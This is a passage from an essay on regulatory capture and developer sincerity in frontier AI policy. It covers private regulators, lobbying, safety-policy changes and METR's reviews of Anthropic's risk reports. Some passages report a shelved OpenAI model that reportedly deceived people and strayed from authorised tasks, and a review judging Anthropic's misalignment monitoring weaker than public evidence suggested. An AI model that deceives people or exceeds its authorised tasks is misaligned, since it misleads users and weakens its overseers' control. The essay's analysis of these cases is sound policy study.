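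Metcalf's definition of capture covers any organisation, not just an AI company, that uses its economic or political power to enrich itself unjustly through regulation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract many other interests. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, which have some of the most powerful lobbies in the United States. An agency with authority over all frontier models would give them one place to apply pressure. Lawyers, for instance, could ask it to require a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from an AI system. Ball accepts that such groups are entitled to argue for their interests, but he wants elected legislators to settle those arguments openly.

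This is a serious objection to a general AI agency. It is weaker against one that deals only with catastrophic risk, because a bar association would struggle to present competition from chatbots as a danger comparable to a pathogen. But Congress could later widen the agency's remit, and the objection would then be stronger.

Ball's alternative builds on the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. A government commission would license several private regulators, and AI developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would set standards and audit its members every year. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the members had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

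Ball would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator by making that choice risky. Suppose companies A and B both join lenient regulator C, and one of B's models causes serious harm because C did its job badly. The commission could revoke C's licence, and both companies would lose their legal protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid C from the start.

The threat would work best if each regulator had only a few members. If C oversaw most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate to do it, much as governments hesitate to let a very large bank fail. The commission would also need to recognise a negligent regulator, preferably before a disaster. Companies could lobby the commission too, a danger Ball would limit by giving it no broad power to write rules.

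*Both eyes open* (2023) similarly argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one public body. But its formal model leaves out capture, and the paper concedes that if being first to market is valuable enough, what companies can offer a regulator may outweigh any government incentive.

### Expertise that companies do not control

The most direct defence against capture through information is for an agency to employ its own engineers, who can tell when a company's benchmark measures the wrong thing. The main cost is salaries. Dickinson cites a 2025 report by Congress's audit office that found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, partly because government pay is uncompetitive. Still, Ball, who is sceptical of government regulators, acknowledges that by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes hired able people.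 He worries more about funding. The bureau enforcing export controls on AI chips, he points out, has too little money and outdated computers, even though its work often wins support from both parties.

Dickinson notes that technically skilled officials may still not know how companies use their systems in practice or weigh one aim against another. An agency therefore needs a legal right to see models and internal records, as well as staff who understand them.

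Who pays the experts also matters. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical advisers sometimes make an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because better informed people write more sensible rules, but this explanation would be harder to trust if AI companies had funded the advisers' posts. Another expert said that some government roles are funded only if a third party pays for them.

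Independent funding for research and computing power would let academics study large models without a company's help. Companies could still promote researchers who already agree with them, for example by offering them seats on advisory boards, and those researchers may be completely sincere. Public funding can only ensure that researchers with other views can also afford to work, which would be expensive at the scale of frontier models. Technology companies also sponsor major conferences on the social effects of computing, including, according to Birhane and colleagues, the one where they presented their own paper.

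### Open procedures

Notice and comment, the procedure for public comments on proposed rules, lets anyone contradict a company on the record. Universities and civil society groups make good use of it, but individuals are at a disadvantage because a typical citizen cannot easily supply data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained these.

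Some scholars recommend a public advocate, an official whose job is to argue for people who cannot hire experts. The advocate would cost relatively little but would have to decide which of the public's many interests to represent. Comment periods also take time, which is a problem when the technology changes within months, and they open only after officials have a draft. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought the stage before a draft exists was potentially the most important, because it determines what the law will look like.

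Disclosing contacts made during drafting would cover that earlier stage. The public could read Anthropic's draft bill only because Politico published it, and learned of Mark Zuckerberg's part in the White House Accord from unnamed sources. A rule could require legislators and officials to publish any draft text a company gave them, with its date and author, when they introduce a bill or announce an agreement. Researchers could then compare the company's wording with the final version, which would provide much of the causal evidence that Carpenter's standard requires.

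Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One expected the disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly, and another had been to dinners that stretched the gift limits as far as possible. A third was more hopeful and considered federal laws on lobbying and foreign agents effective and strictly enforced. Publishing drafts should work better than listing meetings, because a list does not show what the participants wanted. Companies could respond by giving more advice aloud, and the written advice officials receive might become less candid. Small charities would have to follow the same rules as Meta, but sending a copy of a document takes little work.

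### Moves between companies and agencies

An official who hopes to join a frontier developer has a reason not to annoy it. Waiting periods after government service weaken that motive, and conflict-of-interest rules can keep officials hired from a developer away from its models. The experts Wei and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much this movement of staff mattered in 2024. Some saw no major problem yet, while one expected it to reach the scale seen in the defence industry once companies' profits depended on how an agency interpreted a single line of law.

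Strict limits would make it harder to hire the technical staff that an agency needs most. One expert compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s and said that AI policy had few credible leaders who were independent of industry and would not seek a job there after working in government. A five-year ban on working for any AI company would be a large sacrifice for a 30-year-old engineer, who might refuse the government job. A shorter ban on lobbying former colleagues would be a much smaller sacrifice and would still prevent some of the most troubling conduct. Officials must also be able to apply the rules, but one expert said that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognise a conflict of interest.

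Ball suggests similar limits for private regulators. They could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keep recent employees of frontier developers off their boards, and cap the proportion of employees with an industry background. A cap is easy to check, but it treats someone who left a company in protest the same as someone who hopes to return.

### Who should run the tests

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, the arrangement that worried Khan, but they are exposed to politics, since Congress can cut their budget and a president can replace their director. If they make a mistake, there may also be nobody else to catch it.

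Private testers can often hire faster and try different methods, and a developer that distrusts one can go to another. That freedom also lets developers shop for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's proposed remedies, a common fund and random assignment, would address the financial motive but not cultural capture. One expert noted that auditors already attend and speak at the same events as the companies they assess. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as METR's do at Anthropic, learn far more than outsiders but also spend their days among its staff.

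A government agency could make private testing more reliable by repeating a sample of the tests. Suppose private evaluators carried out 40 assessments a year and the agency repeated four, chosen at random. Each assessment would have a one in ten chance of being checked, and an evaluator that had missed an obvious danger could lose its licence. The agency would need far fewer staff than if it tested every model itself. It could also repeat every assessment of the few most dangerous models, where a one in ten chance of catching a mistake would be much too low.

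## Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

Developers' motives for warning of catastrophe are a separate matter from whether the warning is true and whether the law they propose is any good. Suspicion of regulatory capture often begins with the suspicion that developers give these warnings because they are good for business.

Suppose a lift manufacturer warns a city that the cables in its older buildings may snap, and asks for a law making owners replace every lift over 20 years old. Engineers find many cables badly worn, so the warning is true, but the sales director who wrote it had never looked at a cable and only wanted orders. The law is also bad, because replacing a cable costs far less than replacing a lift. In another city, the director might believe the warning and be wrong about the cables, yet ask for yearly inspections that the city should have had anyway.

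OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 was probably an honest mistake. The critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company then released the full model in stages over the rest of the year. No disaster followed. The people who made the decision may well have believed the warning, and a staged release was a precaution that required little sacrifice, even if the fear was premature.

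Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine and agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, so even a sincere chief executive could be the wrong person to set the pace.

### Costly signals

A company's warning that AI is dangerous is evidence that the company believes it only if a company that didn't believe it would have been less likely to give the warning. This can be the case when the warning has drawbacks that an insincere company would be less willing to accept. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of this kind of signal in 1973, using job applicants as his example. An employer can learn something about an applicant's ability from a difficult degree, even one that teaches nothing useful,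 if less able applicants would find it too much trouble to get.

For a developer, let C be the cost of a safety measure, such as delaying a model. Let G be what the company gains from being seen to take it, in recruits, customers and friendlier officials. A sincere company also places some value, S, on making the danger smaller. It will delay the model if G + S is at least C, while an insincere company needs G alone to cover the cost. The delay therefore tells the two apart only when

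G < C ≤ G + S

With invented figures in millions of dollars, and S set at 80:

| Cost of the delay | Gain from being seen to delay | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | Delays | Delays |
| 100 | 60 | Delays | Releases |
| 100 | 120 | Delays | Delays |
| 200 | 60 | Releases | Releases |

"Sincere" here means that a company believes its warning and cares enough to accept some cost because of it. The definition includes caring because a company that believed in the danger but accepted it for profit would behave just like one that didn't believe in it. Delaying a product doesn't show that a company is sincere if the delay costs little or earns back what it cost. A company that refuses a delay costing 200 may still be sincere.

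Four tests follow from this:

- **Acting first.** Does the company bind itself before it asks for others to be bound?
- **Accepting harm.** Does it support rules that would cost it something, or only rules it already meets?
- **Consistency in private.** A public call for regulation is cheap if lobbyists can undo it behind closed doors. Do they ask for the same thing?
- **Keeping promises.** A promise costs little on the day a company makes it. Does the company keep it when the price rises?

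### Acting first and accepting harm

Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026 gave several companies a chance to act on their words. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), Altman promised the same within hours, and Elon Musk replied with the words of the title. President Trump then called the premise a "sick conspiracy", and by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had defended it again. Grech concluded that Musk had given up nothing by endorsing Amodei's call.

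Despite the earlier silence, OpenAI followed up on Altman's promise in November by announcing agreements with four embedded assessors. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched xAI the same year. xAI later signed the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator.

Embedded evaluators are probably the easiest of Amodei's three steps for a company to accept. They take up staff time and may cause embarrassment, but they don't slow development. Amodei made the harder part, a limit on the rate of progress, depend on coordination with other companies. Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run by at least six weeks is therefore the better evidence that it believes its warnings.

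Support for a rule is weak evidence of sincerity when the company already complies with it, as Anthropic largely did with SB 53. Anthropic's proposal for a lower compute threshold is stronger evidence because the threshold would cover more of its own models. OpenAI's support for compulsory evaluation by CAISI is also some evidence of sincerity, even though the company could still release the model.

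### What companies ask for in private

When Altman toured world capitals in May 2023 calling for global regulation of AI, OpenAI had already asked European officials for weaker rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on European Commission documents obtained through freedom of information requests.

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. They worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company did not explain what good regulation should look like. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The paper asked for several changes:

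- Officials should drop an amendment that would have made systems high risk if they generated content people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should escape the high-risk category.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

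The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said OpenAI "got what they asked for". Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI may not have caused the change. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum.

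OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the Act and the technology had since changed. The dates support its defence, since it wrote the white paper before ChatGPT existed, and Altman's licensing proposal in May 2023 concerned models above a certain capability. A company can consistently think that GPT-3 needs little regulation and that a much stronger successor needs a licence. The request about safety updates was also reasonable. But the documents Perrigo describes show OpenAI asking for lighter duties and never for heavier ones, while Altman's speeches gave the impression that it wanted heavier ones. In May he also told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but later withdrew the remark.

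Anthropic faces a similar complaint over the draft bill it circulated in 2026. Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answers that a company is asking for whatever is in the bill it circulates, and that a weak template can anchor the negotiations.

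In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure passing it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic's published framework would have let Congress replace state laws only with something at least as strong.

Sincere organisations also lobby for less than they want, to help a bill pass. A company is more suspect when it privately works against something it publicly demands. Neither company looks very good by that standard. OpenAI's private requests contradicted the tone of its public statements more than their content. If Mowshowitz is right about state law, Anthropic's draft contradicted one of its published conditions, although after the leak the company promised to revise the wording.

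### When the price of a promise rises

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped the promise to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* suggests a simpler explanation, that the promise had become too expensive. The post bases this suspicion on the timing and admits that outsiders can't see the company's reasons.

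One company stopping alone would also have done little for the world's safety in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. But a pause was a much less distant prospect by 2026, so Anthropic did badly on this test. In its defence, it announced the change openly, and a pause by a careful company could hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic could have addressed that worry by promising to pause only if its main competitors did, which is close to what Amodei later proposed in his plan for coordination.

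Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is much weaker than the old promise, because outsiders can't check when a company has changed its mind the way they can check whether a model has reached a test score.

Anthropic revised the policy again in July 2026. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of the dangers from its models, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Developers sometimes have good reason to change a threshold, because tests can become less informative as models improve. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. Still, a company invites suspicion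 when it changes a threshold just as its models approach it.

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company loosen its safety commitments if competitors are less careful. Using the clause would not break OpenAI's promise, but the promise deserves less weight because of it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a launch in such a close race is expensive, so this is some of the best evidence that OpenAI takes its own tests seriously.

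The delay isn't conclusive evidence of sincerity, because an AI agent that deceives its users and strays from its task is also a bad product. After the Hugging Face incident in July, a second accident could have cost OpenAI far more than the delay. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A clearer test would be whether a company delayed a model that customers loved and whose only failing was a danger to other people, such as helping someone with a pathogen.

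### A faster company that urges slowing down

While Amodei was calling for slower progress, METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

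METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The tasks also tend to have clear answers, unlike much real research.

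METR's finding mainly supports the truth of Amodei's warning and does not show that he is a hypocrite. Most of the year that METR measured came before he published his essay on 12 September, and he had given the acceleration as his first reason for wanting to slow down. Continued acceleration at Anthropic through 2027 would count against his sincerity if he went on asking others to hold back.

Anthropic's Risk Report is harder to defend. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to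 calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The July version of Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models cross it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's official *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and finds it only plausible that they had passed the early warning threshold.

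This episode doesn't fit well with the theory that developers exaggerate danger to advertise their products. A company trying to sound powerful would have rounded 1.97 up. Anthropic chose cautious public wording when a higher number might have triggered its own policy, while Amodei used dramatic language in an essay about what the whole industry should do. That pattern suggests ordinary self-interest, though genuine uncertainty could also explain it.

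Anthropic gave a stronger warning in the papers it filed for its share listing, where it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. American companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so faking a warning in a filing is riskier than faking one in a blog post. However, the law gives companies more reason to mention a risk than to leave it out, and their lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of.

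### Outside checks on a company's own account

METR could compare the two versions of the Risk Report only because Anthropic let it read both, and its access had limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to hide that information whether it feared a race or feared losing its lead, so readers can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

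An earlier METR review examined a different danger, that Anthropic's models might act against their instructions in high-stakes work. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

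If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the next model may not be safe.

The reviewers worked only from the internal report, under terms agreed before METR's staff got nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Allowing such a critical review to be published weeks before a planned share listing was fairly risky for the company, and counts in its favour. The power to veto still makes the published record less reliable, because readers can't know about reviews that a company has blocked.

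Some errors in a company's account need no motive, so they can't be tested for sincerity, but an outsider with the data can find them. In its May review of the previous risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests.

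### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company worried about AI can justify building it, because a successful, careful company can start a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices. In recruitment, for example, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

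He admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that leading also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. A smaller worry of his is that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

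Some evidence supports each view. Competitors did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic, and OpenAI followed it on embedded evaluators. But METR's finding makes the downside of leading look larger than it did a year earlier. How to weigh that influence against the downside depends mostly on how hard AI safety is. If careful operation is nearly enough, spreading good practice through the industry could justify some extra speed. If the problem needs many more years of research, a faster race with better evaluators may still end badly.

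The race to the top also weakens the tests of sincerity, because it works by making safety profitable. In the model, this means raising G until an insincere company takes the same steps as a sincere one. The public would benefit, since it needs evaluators to have access more than it needs to know why a company granted it, but the practices would last only while they were profitable.

### When caution pays

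Anthropic may have profited considerably from its restraint in the autumn of 2026. The company was preparing what Chan and Huamani describe as possibly the biggest share listing ever, and Karpf notes that it was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk the company's marketing department. A warning that AI agents could take over the internet also implies that the company selling them has a powerful product. But investors might equally have disliked hearing that the company wanted to slow down, and outsiders cannot easily tell which effect was larger.

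Suppose a legislator initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not. If 80 percent of sincere companies in its position would delay a model, but only 20 percent of insincere ones would, a delay should raise the legislator's estimate to 80 percent. If an upcoming share listing would lead 60 percent of insincere companies to delay, instead of 20 percent, the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity and should raise the estimate only to 57 percent.

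A company may act against its own interests because it has to. Mowshowitz points out that circumstances not obvious from outside sometimes force Anthropic's decisions. In June 2026, for example, export controls took two of its models off the market, and a reader who knew only that the models had disappeared might have credited the company with restraint.

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) suggests that Amodei's views deserve attention but also "healthy skepticism", because he has a large financial stake. This seems right for any developer's chief executive. Employees can provide somewhat better evidence of sincerity. Trent reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment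 work at the company, agreed and estimated the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years.

Trent sees these statements as part of the same marketing. But Coxon resigned from a leading AI company shortly before its share listing, which would be an expensive way to help market it and is hard to explain if nobody inside believed the warnings. The resignation is much weaker evidence that the warnings are true. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and colleagues who have worked together for years can easily share the same mistake.
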